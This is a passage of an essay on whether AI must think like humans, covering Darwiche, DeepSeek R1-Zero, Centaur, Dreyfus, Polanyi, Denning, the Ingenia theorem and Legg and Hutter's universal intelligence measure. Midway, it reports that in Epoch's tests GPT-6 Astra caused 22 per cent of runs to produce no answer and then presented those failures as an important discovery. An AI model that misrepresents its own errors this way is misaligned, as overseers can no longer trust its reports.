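A few months before AlphaGo Zero appeared, Darwiche (2017) offered another explanation in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*. He argued that machines were matching people without human methods because many of the tasks had never needed human-level intelligence.

Darwiche compared two ways of finding a dog in a photograph. A model-based program represents knowledge about dogs and reasons with it. A function-based program fits a function from pixels to labels, as a physics student fits a curve to measurements, though the function is far more complicated. Most AI researchers had expected perception and language to need the first approach, and were surprised when the second succeeded.

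Darwiche gave three reasons for the success. Researchers had become better at fitting functions, thanks to more data, faster computers and improved statistics. They had also discovered that some useful tasks correspond to functions simple enough to fit. Finally, they had relaxed their standards. Early machine translation researchers measured how far a program fell short of perfection, because a mistranslated intelligence report could cause a political crisis. Someone who can't read French and wants the gist of a web page compares the translation with having none, and is happy with anything that helps.

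He thought the tasks neural networks had mastered barely matched what many animals can do. Eagles see better than any laboratory system, cats navigate better, and dogs respond to speech. When somebody objected that no animal plays Go, he answered that AlphaGo combined neural networks with search and other decades-old techniques. He thought it was an open question whether a single fitted function could play Go competitively.

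Darwiche was right that a task can seem to need human thought when it doesn't. This counts against the method claim for those tasks. A defender can still say that the remaining tasks are different, but the set of remaining tasks keeps changing. Darwiche asked whether deep learning could pass a science test at the level of a competent middle-school pupil. In 2019 the Allen Institute for AI's Aristo program, which relied heavily on language models, scored above 90 per cent on the text-only multiple-choice questions in New York's eighth-grade science exam.

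In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind used chess to answer a version of his question about Go. They trained a network on positions from 10 million games, in which the engine Stockfish had scored each move. The network played fast online games against people at grandmaster strength without looking ahead. But Stockfish had looked ahead extensively to produce the scores, so the training data contained the results of search.

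No machine's success can disprove the claim that matching people requires human-like methods if people decide after each success that the task was never a real test of intelligence. Darwiche's argument therefore explains what machines had already done better than it predicts where they would stop.

### What language models take from people

Large language models complicate the argument for both sides. Sutton's supporters can point out that a simple learning procedure, given enormous amounts of computation, outperformed decades of work on hand-written grammars, but their opponents can reply that the models learned from people. AlphaGo Zero could do without human games because the rules of Go determine who wins. Nobody has written down the rules of conversation, so developers of language models began with text that people had written.

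Training a language model has two main stages. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Developers then reward it for answers that people prefer or that pass some check. The reward for passing a check doesn't depend on whether the model reached its answer as a person would.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described a clear case in 2025. To train a model called R1-Zero, its researchers had it write a group of answers to each mathematics or programming problem. A program checked the answers and gave each one a reward *r*. The researchers then compared each reward with the rest of its group, using

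*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

and adjusted the model to make answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. They showed it no worked solutions at this stage. Its score on problems from a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 per cent to more than 70 per cent, and it began writing longer answers and going back to check them.

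R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For the public version, R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on some readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek found that this reward made the reasoning easier for people to follow but slightly reduced performance.

Despite the shared "Zero" in their names, R1-Zero relied more on human data than AlphaGo Zero did. Its underlying model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) before the reward stage began. Its ability to recheck its work may have come partly from text in which people do the same.

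Training on human data and using human-like methods are therefore separate matters. Text records the results of thought but only some of the thinking, so a model can learn to produce the same sentences by a different method. Claude, for example, learned from people how to explain carrying the 1 in addition, but developed its own way of getting the answer. A system can also use a somewhat human-like method without learning from human data. AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero that also mastered chess, trained without human games, yet it searched only about 60,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish searched about 60 million. It relied on judgement about which moves to examine, so its approach was closer to a grandmaster's than Deep Blue's was, though it still examined thousands of times as many positions as any person does.

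The amount of data is the most obvious remaining difference. The researchers who run the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. DeepSeek's model trained on roughly 100,000 times as much. This is the same kind of gap as in the Frostbite example, but much larger. After training, a language model can learn a new task from a few examples, but it needs far more experience than a person to reach that point.

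Silver and Sutton argued in a 2025 essay, "Welcome to the Era of Experience", that high-quality human data was running out and that machines would have to learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions. If they are right, human text may prove to be a starting point, as human games were for the first AlphaGo. Their argument is harder to apply to work where nobody can quickly tell whether an action succeeded.

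### Do stronger models become more human-like?

The method claim implies that machines should work more like people as they approach human ability. Vision researchers can test this because they have detailed records of how people and monkeys respond to images.

For some years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also did better at predicting primate behaviour and activity in the visual parts of the brain. Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre reported in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) that, on three benchmarks, the match with primates levelled off, and in some cases got worse, as networks reached or passed human accuracy. They suspect that the best networks now rely on image features that primates don't use.

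Greater accuracy and human-likeness can still go together. In 2022 Thomas Fel, Linsley, Serre and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts of each picture that people had marked as important. The networks became more human-like without losing accuracy. Scale also sometimes helps. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, people identify it by shape about 96 per cent of the time, while older networks mostly used texture. In 2023 Google's ViT-22B, a very large vision model, used shape 87 per cent of the time. These results suggest that an accurate network can be made more human-like, but that training for accuracy alone does not reliably achieve this.

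Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log₂ *P*(word | preceding words), and people tend to read more slowly when surprisal is high. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found in 2023 that larger language models were better at predicting the next word but worse at predicting how long people would spend on it. Names caused much of the problem, because the larger models had been trained on so much text that they could predict names that readers found surprising.

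In a more ambitious project, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues deliberately tried to make a language model human-like. They built Centaur, described in *Nature* in 2025, by further training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also predicted choices well when the stories and structure of the tasks changed, and its internal activity predicted brain scans better than it had before the extra training.

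Critics doubt that predicting people's choices shows how people make them. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the descriptions of some tasks with an instruction to choose option A, and found that Centaur often still gave the answers that suited the original task. This suggests that the model was using statistical patterns in the material instead of following the instructions. Defenders can reply that Centaur was not trained for these tests, though a good theory of human memory should still predict memory's best-known limit.

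Even if the critics are wrong, Centaur doesn't support the claim that machines need human-like methods to match people. Llama's general ability did not make it human-like. The unmodified model predicted human choices less well than Centaur, and Binz and colleagues had to train it on millions of examples to improve its predictions.

### A counterexample and a cluttered chart

In July 2026 a language model settled the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical question that people had been unable to answer since 1939. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to look for a counterexample.

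The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. If it is never zero, someone who knows a point's destination and roughly where it started can work out exactly where it started. The conjecture was that the destination alone would then always be enough.

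Fable's map takes three numbers and has a Jacobian determinant of −2 everywhere. But it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, so it has no inverse. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with a computer proof checker. The conjecture is false in three or more dimensions and remains open in two.

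*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), by the mathematician Terence Tao, explains why the counterexample was so hard to find. Tao notes that anyone can check it quickly, but that it looks like a miracle. For a map of this kind, 1,329 coefficients in the determinant have to cancel, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thought it was highly unlikely to have been found by brute force.

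Mathematicians later worked out a geometric explanation. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. Someone who knows roughly which factor it was can still recover the exact pair, provided that the linear and quadratic polynomials have no root in common. Multiplication is therefore a map that can be undone locally but not globally. The remaining step is to reduce the problem to three dimensions so that the pairs form an ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could verify that one particular way of doing this works, but he had no fully satisfying geometric reason for it.

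Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that current AI gives mathematicians the "how" without the "why". He said he could check that the answer was correct, but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Lake and colleagues had treated explanation as central to human thought, and in this case people supplied the explanation after the machine had produced its answer.

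The counterexample shows that a model can surpass every human mathematician on a particular problem. It is weaker evidence about method, because the formula doesn't show how Fable found it. Tao's remark about brute force makes a Deep Blue-style search unlikely, so the model may have used something like a mathematician's insight. Anthropic described Claude's methods in more detail for another project, on the Riemann zeta function. Claude had separate copies of itself review its proofs, look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. It also downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found the result. Mathematicians do all of these things, although one person can't act as several independent referees.

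The same generation of models can fail at ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work in November. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 per cent of that standard on average and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

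*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives examples from an earlier round of the tests. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer. It then presented the failures as an important discovery about those models. Claude Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart too cluttered to read. The models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgement.

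They also struggled to invent new methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to find a training technique as useful as one human researchers had recently published. Even with thousands of dollars of computing time, the models' best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the published technique's benefit.

This combination would be very strange in a person, because we would expect someone who could settle the Jacobian conjecture to notice that an experiment had cut off its own answers. A supporter of the method claim can argue that the models lack what Lake and colleagues described, a causal model of the situation that they could use to work out why the answers were missing. That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't show that only human methods can fix the failures. Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could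 usually do it acceptably on the first attempt.

### What is left of the method claim

The strict claim that machines can match people only by thinking as people do is false for chess and Go. It could still be true for general ability, because no machine yet does everything a capable person can do, but it has become much less plausible. The models that come closest learned from far more data than any person does, became less human-like in some ways as they improved, and have strengths and weaknesses that no person has.

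A looser version of the claim is more defensible. In *The Book of Why* (2018), Judea Pearl argued that any thinker, human or computer, needs a causal model to work out what would happen in situations it has never met. This requirement concerns what a mind has to do, which Wang would call resemblance in function, and engineers remain free to choose the mechanism. They may not even have to build the function in. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni showed that a standard neural network could learn to combine familiar words and rules in new ways about as systematically as people do, if it practised on a long series of small tasks designed to require this.

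AI has also depended on people for data. Every leading language model was first trained on human writing, and nobody has shown that a machine could acquire the same range of abilities without it. But getting knowledge from people gives engineers no reason to copy how people think.

The best remaining argument for copying human methods is that people can learn from little data. Children learn a language from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs, and nobody knows how to build a machine that does the same. Engineers don't need to solve this problem where data are plentiful or a computer can check the answers. But human methods of learning may still be the best ones to copy in fields where each experiment takes a year or each example is a patient with a rare disease.

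## Is a human-like machine out of reach?

Some critics accept that AI means building a human-like mind and conclude that the field is bound to fail. One group argues that machines can't acquire the large part of human intelligence that nobody can put into words. This argument dates from the 1950s and 1960s and has become much weaker since neural networks began learning skills that nobody had described. A newer argument, published in 2024, is a mathematical proof that learning to behave like a person would take a computer an impossibly long time, but the proof has a serious gap.

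### Dreyfus and the rules for applying rules

In 1965 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus for the summer, expecting an impartial assessment of AI. He wrote *Alchemy and AI*, which compared the field to trying to turn base metals into gold. He developed the argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

Dreyfus mainly attacked the idea that intelligent behaviour consists of following rules, even unconsciously. He thought rules were mostly for beginners. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart used the example of driving. An instructor may tell a learner to change gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the state of the road without consulting a rule.

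A programmer might answer that the experienced driver is following a more complicated rule. Dreyfus replied that every rule has exceptions that depend on the situation, so the program needs further rules for recognising situations, and those rules have exceptions too. People avoid this regress because they are already in a situation that matters to them. They have bodies, needs and an upbringing, so a tired person sees a chair as somewhere to sit without working it out from facts about chairs and knees. Dreyfus thought a computer would need all this background as explicit facts, and that nobody could finish listing them.

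Dreyfus was right that AI would take much longer than its founders expected. In 1957 Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. But Dreyfus was less reliable about what programs could do without human intuition. He mocked the chess programs of the mid-1960s and then lost to one, Mac Hack, in 1967. He and his brother also expected expert systems to become competent but rarely expert, although MYCIN had already matched Stanford's faculty at treating meningitis.

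Dreyfus recognised that his main objection didn't apply to neural networks, because nobody has to write their rules. In a 1988 essay, the brothers raised a different one. Any set of examples fits many possible patterns, and a network may pick one that no person would. Hubert Dreyfus later illustrated this with a story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to spot tanks among trees that had instead learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The brothers argued that a network would reliably generalise as people do only if it shared human needs and emotions and had a human-like body. This objection has lasted better, and the trick that beats KataGo is well-documented evidence of a network learning the wrong pattern. But it is an objection to human-like AI, not to AI in general, since KataGo still plays Go better than any person who doesn't know the trick.

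### Polanyi's bicycle

Michael Polanyi, who had argued with Turing about machine intelligence in 1949, used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't state. He summed up the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face from a crowd but usually can't say how.

His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting turn keeps the bicycle up. For a lean of angle *θ* at speed *v*, the turn that balances the bicycle has radius *r*, where

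1/*r* = *g* tan *θ* / *v*²

and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, the same lean therefore calls for a turn four times as wide. Hardly any cyclists know this, and Polanyi pointed out that learning the formula wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

The example also shows that knowledge can be tacit for one person and explicit for another, so somebody else may be able to analyse and program a skill that its owner can't explain. Engineers can use the physics that cyclists don't know. In 2005 the Japanese electronics company Murata demonstrated a small robot that rode a bicycle, using motion sensors and a flywheel to keep its balance.

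Face recognition is a better test, because for decades nobody could write adequate rules for it. In 2014 Yaniv Taigman and colleagues at Facebook trained a neural network on about 4.4 million labelled photographs of some 4,000 people. On a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person, the network was right 97.35 per cent of the time, compared with about 97.5 per cent for people. The researchers supplied examples, and training adjusted the network's connections until it could do the task, so they never had to discover how people recognise faces.

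### Denning's two mistakes

In *Turing's Mistake*, the computer scientist Denning (2026) applies Polanyi's idea to current AI. He blames the field's pursuit of AGI on two assumptions he finds in Turing's 1950 paper: that intelligence doesn't need a body, and that the imitation game can show whether a machine is intelligent.

Turing expected a machine to do without much of a body. In the 1950 paper he cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that a teacher can educate a pupil so long as they can communicate somehow. But he had doubts about language. In a 1948 report, he considered giving a machine cameras, microphones and wheels and letting it roam the countryside, but rejected the idea as too slow. He then listed subjects a machine without a body might learn, and worried that languages depended too much on sense organs and movement for such a machine to learn them. Language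 models have since learned them from text. Turing also never claimed that every thinking machine would pass the imitation game.

According to the publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, Denning identifies five kinds of tacit knowledge that elude machine learning: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture. To illustrate the lack of common sense, he uses Cyc, whose builders had collected 25 million entries after 40 years without giving it enough common sense to make expert systems into experts. His example of a performance skill is a virtuoso violinist who can play beautifully but can't tell a pupil how.

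Denning calls the obstacle the "representation problem". A computer can only work on data and instructions that somebody or something has encoded in physical form. People don't know how the body holds tacit knowledge, so he concludes they can't encode it for a machine.

But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a person doesn't have to do the encoding. Facebook's face-recognition network stores its skill as millions of numbers that training produced. The violin example has the same weakness. Violinists can't put their skill into words, but their pupils still learn it by watching, listening, trying and being corrected. If a pupil can learn without a full description, the lack of one doesn't by itself show that a machine can't.

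Denning partly concedes this. He expects neural networks to form their own "machine tacit knowledge" that people can't read, just as machines can't read ours. He is right that a network may learn a skill in an alien form, as Claude did with addition. However, his argument then supports only the narrower claim that machines won't have *our* tacit knowledge. They may still be able to do what we do with it.

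Denning also argues that a robot violinist couldn't know how it feels to play or hear beautiful music. This may be true, but it concerns experience more than ability. A robot without feelings might still learn which performances move an audience. To show that it couldn't, Denning would need separate evidence that having the feeling is the only way to learn this.

### What machines have learned without instructions

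Cyc was an attempt to write common sense down, so its failure is weak evidence about machines that learn from examples. In the 2010s researchers tested common sense with questions like this: if a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, which of the two is too big? Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer, and grammar alone doesn't determine it. In 2019 a language model that Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues had trained on many similar puzzles answered about 90 per cent of a standard set correctly. Some of the test's designers later agreed that machines had beaten it but denied that the test had captured common sense, which suggests that the questions were easier than they had seemed.

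By 2026, language models could do much more than this. They could pass for human in a text conversation, learn unfamiliar games without instructions and disprove the Jacobian conjecture. Denning predicts that language models will not reach the objective of the Turing test, which he describes as showing machine thought indistinguishable from human thought. This prediction is already false for conversation, though it could still be true for thought. The test can't show whether a machine's thought is indistinguishable from a human's.

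Machines have also learned physical skills. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann, Davide Scaramuzza and colleagues reported that their racing drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. Nobody had to extract the champions' know-how, because Swift learned to fly mostly by trial and error in a simulator and then adjusted to data from real flights. But it had trained for one course, and the human pilots coped better with crashes and changes in lighting. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside its training data, though it sometimes failed at tasks a person would find easy.

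Tacit knowledge is still hard for machines to learn when little of it is recorded. There are millions of photographs of faces, but few records of how hard a carpenter presses on a chisel, or of why an experienced manager decides not to send an email. This may help explain why the models Epoch tested on its own staff's work did better at well-defined tasks than at ones that called for judgement. Engineers therefore have a reason to collect better data or let machines practise, and those remedies could still work.

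### A proof about learning to be human

Dreyfus, Polanyi and Denning base their arguments on knowledge that people can't put into words. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues offer a proof that would apply even if all human skills were computations and an engineer had perfect records of them. They accept that a human-like program could exist, but argue that finding one by learning from data is infeasible.

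They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and there is no error in her data. Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A* of at most a given size *K* that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

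Here *s* is a situation described in *n* bits, *B* is the set of possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours people might show in that situation. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random from *B* is in *B*ₛ, and *ε*(*n*) is the margin by which the program must beat that chance. The margin can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

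The standard is deliberately very low. Suppose each situation is someone walking towards a door, described by 200 yes-or-no facts, and the only behaviours are holding the door and letting it close. If people would do just one of these in each situation, random guessing is right half the time. With a margin of 1/*n*, here 1/200, a program that was right 50.5 per cent of the time would pass. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time she tries, provided her chance of success isn't negligible.

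The theorem, which van Rooij and colleagues call the Ingenia Theorem, states that no method can do this in a reasonable time. It relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some efficient program of limited size predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the puzzle is to determine which is true. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, had proved that problems of this kind are NP-hard, which means that a fast way to solve them would give a fast way to solve every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as finding a timetable with no clashes.

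The proof then works by contradiction:

1. Assume that somebody has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it examples from the puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples, repeat the process several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program beats chance, answer that a perfect one exists, and otherwise that none does.

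This would solve the puzzle quickly and with high probability. The result therefore depends on the assumption that even methods using random choices can't solve all NP problems quickly (NP ⊄ BPP). Most computer scientists accept this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that as situations approach real-world complexity, the time and data needed become astronomical. They conclude that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that behaves unlike people in a vast number of situations. They think building one mental ability at a time wouldn't help, because combining the parts would be intractable too. They also reject the claim that AGI is inevitable, since a promise to find something means little without a feasible way to search for it.

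### Guerzhoy finds the gap

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) locates the error in the second step. Dr. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn from records of human behaviour, but the proof allows the examples to come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the puzzle.

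Even if no fast method can learn every possible pattern of door-holding, one may still be able to learn the pattern that people actually follow. Suppose people hold the door when somebody is a few steps behind them or has their hands full. A simple learning program could discover this from a few hundred examples. Now suppose people instead combine all 200 facts with a secret key, as encryption software does, and hold the door only if the scrambled result begins with a 1. The records would have the same form, but if the encryption is secure, a fast method without the key could do no better than guess.

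Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that a computer can't learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that a neural network learned to classify well in 2012. It would even rule out learning to separate bright images from dark ones. The mathematics stays the same if either task replaces "human behaviour". Van Rooij and colleagues have proved that some patterns are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples, which computer scientists already believed.

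Another limitation comes from the puzzle itself. Hirahara notes that in his hard cases, standard algebra can easily find a rule that fits the data. The difficulty is deciding whether a much shorter program would do the same job. An engineer could avoid this difficulty by allowing a longer program, but that would not work in the encryption example.

Defenders of the theorem could try to show that human behaviour contains unlearnable patterns. People can carry out complicated procedures with pencil and paper, including encryption. Guerzhoy replies that their written working might also be in the data, which would make learning easier, and that people may mostly follow procedures for which code already exists. He adds that some learning methods suit particular kinds of data, as the networks used for images do, so a proof about human behaviour would have to take the structure of that behaviour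 into account. He doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour.

Existing programs are also evidence against van Rooij and colleagues' claim that AI systems fail to capture human behaviour even approximately. Maia-3 and Centaur both predict people's choices far better than chance. In chess, Maia-3 correctly predicts a person's move more than half the time, although there are often 30 or more legal moves. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that chess is a narrow domain with fixed rules, and that their theorem concerns increasingly complex situations. That is a fair answer, but it means we can infer little from the theorem about how far a real system can get.

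In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If human language comes from physical organisms, and a physical process produced those organisms, then producing them was either computationally feasible or an exponentially unlikely accident. This is a good reply to the claim that no physical process could feasibly make a human-like mind. It is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution had billions of years and didn't work by learning from records of human behaviour.

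### Theories of mind without replicas

Van Rooij and colleagues want psychologists to keep working with AI, by using ideas from computing to develop and test theories of how people think. They object to what they call "makeism", the belief that building a mind is enough to explain one. Some people extend this to the belief that building a mind is necessary to explain one. Van Rooij and colleagues trace makeism back to early researchers such as Simon.

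One use is to rule out theories that no brain could carry out. Suppose a psychologist proposes that people make sense of a conversation by comparing every combination of 60 beliefs and choosing the one that fits together best. There are 2⁶⁰ combinations, more than a billion billion. If there is no shortcut, the psychologist can tell without building a conversational machine that people can't be doing this and that the theory has to change, perhaps by limiting which beliefs people consider.

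Van Rooij and colleagues also accept simulations, as long as researchers use them to work out what a theory implies. A program that behaves like a person shows only one way of producing the behaviour. People may produce it another way, just as a cash register can reach the same total in decimal or in binary.

This point doesn't depend on the Ingenia Theorem, so the proposal survives Guerzhoy's objection. But it does not rule out learning from large AI models. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) argues for studying people and models in more realistic conditions. It cites an experiment in which people made very different moral judgements about a runaway trolley in virtual reality than when they read about it. A theory that fits only the written version may explain only how people answer questionnaires. Models that can handle realistic scenes give psychologists more demanding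 tests for their theories, even if the models are poor replicas of people.

### If the critics were right

A sound proof that machines can't become human-like would be a strong argument against the human-like form of the goal claim. Researchers might still build partial imitations, such as Maia-3, but trying to build a complete one would be a poor use of their time.

Even if human-like AI is out of reach, human-level AI might not be. Dr. Ingenia's program has to do what people do, so a machine that proved a theorem in a way no mathematician would think of could count as a failure. Her problem also doesn't cover machines that learn by trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero did.

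Someone who also accepts the definition claim would have to say that these machines are not AI. Denning comes close to saying this in his subtitle, *Escaping the Yoke of Unintelligent Machines*, but he thinks a non-human machine intelligence is already emerging in networks of AI agents. He considers it a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines.

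## Can machine intelligence be measured without comparing it to people?

Van Rooij and colleagues judged a program by how often it does what a person would do. According to the measurement claim, all tests of machine intelligence must ultimately work this way, because people can judge intelligence only by comparing it with their own.

Measuring machine intelligence doesn't strictly require comparing it to people. Engineers measure many separate abilities without testing anyone, and *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines general intelligence with a formula that doesn't mention people. But nobody can compute the formula exactly, and its rankings depend on an arbitrary choice. In practice, researchers still test general ability against a human standard.

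Separate abilities are easy to measure without comparing machines to people, as chess ratings show. A proof checker doesn't need a human standard either, because it just accepts or rejects a proof. Even language skill can be measured this way. A program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits, so Matt Mahoney proposed in 1999 that researchers test programs by how much they can compress text. When Legg and Hutter wrote, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits for each character of English, and people needed about 1. The text has to come from people, but researchers can calculate a program's score without knowing the human one.

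General intelligence is harder to measure, because somebody has to decide which abilities count and how much each one matters.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and summarised the common features of those definitions as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they described an agent that repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward from its environment. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. Always guessing one works well with fair coins, but a more intelligent agent would keep count and change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

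The formula covers every environment that a computer could simulate, provided the total reward can't exceed 1. There are infinitely many of these, so Legg and Hutter couldn't weight them equally. They gave more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle in questions such as finding the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although a more complicated rule also fits the four numbers and gives 58.

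The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is then

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum runs over all the environments *μ*. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

On this measure Deep Blue scores very low. Describing chess takes a fairly long program, so chess carries little weight in the score, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter showed that it would score lower than a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards and usually repeats the best one. They didn't use people as the standard, and they weren't sure how well people would score. The human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they wondered whether some learning programs might compare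 well with it.

### A ranking that can flip

A toy example with three environments and two agents shows how the weights work.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Narrow agent's reward | Broad agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 1 |

The narrow agent scores 1 in A and 0 elsewhere, so its total is 1/4 × 1 = 0.25. The broad agent's total is 1/4 × 0.5 + 1/8 × 0.8 + 1/32 × 1, or about 0.256. By this measure, the broad agent is slightly more intelligent, as most people would expect.

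But the length of a program depends on its language. Sorting a list may take a single command in one programming language and a page of instructions in another. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore depends on a particular computer, which they call the reference machine. Suppose that on a different reference machine, the shortest program for A is 1 bit long and the other two stay the same. A's weight rises to 1/2, the narrow agent's total rises to 0.5, and the broad agent's rises only to about 0.381. The narrow agent now counts as more intelligent than the broad one, although neither agent has changed.

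Mathematicians often ignore the choice of reference machine when they measure complexity, because a program of fixed length can translate from one machine to another. Switching machines therefore changes every *K* by at most a fixed number of bits. A difference of 100 bits hardly matters for a file a million bits long. In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, it can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. They admitted that a new reference machine could change how agents rank, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

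Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it and the formula use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter constructed a different machine for the formula, which puts nearly all the weight on one environment where AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to the maximum. AIXI's score then falls almost to 0, while agents that start differently score almost 1. In a similar way, they could give nearly any program almost the highest score available, even an agent that does nothing at all.

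Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". A defender can object that nobody would choose such a contrived machine, and they agree that their examples are unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to find one by looking at how easily each machine can simulate the others, but proved that his method has no solution. Researchers could require a short translation to some agreed machine, but they would still have to agree on that machine.

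This weakens the case that the formula is objective, but it does not make the formula depend on people. Researchers could pick a reference machine, publish the choice and compare agents on that basis, much as economists choose a basket of goods before they measure inflation. Economists can defend their basket by pointing to what people buy, but there is no equally obvious defence for the choice of a reference machine.

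The formula is also impractical because no computer can work out *K* in general. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those run for a very long time, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) avoided this problem by generating random programs in a very small programming language, using them as environments and averaging each agent's rewards. This gives a usable test for simple learning agents, but it fixes the language, and most of the environments are tiny.

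Weighting environments by simplicity is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is reasonable if the measure is meant to predict usefulness. For example, a doctor choosing a treatment needs to do well with real patients, whose bodies may not have a short description.

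### Chollet and the speed of learning

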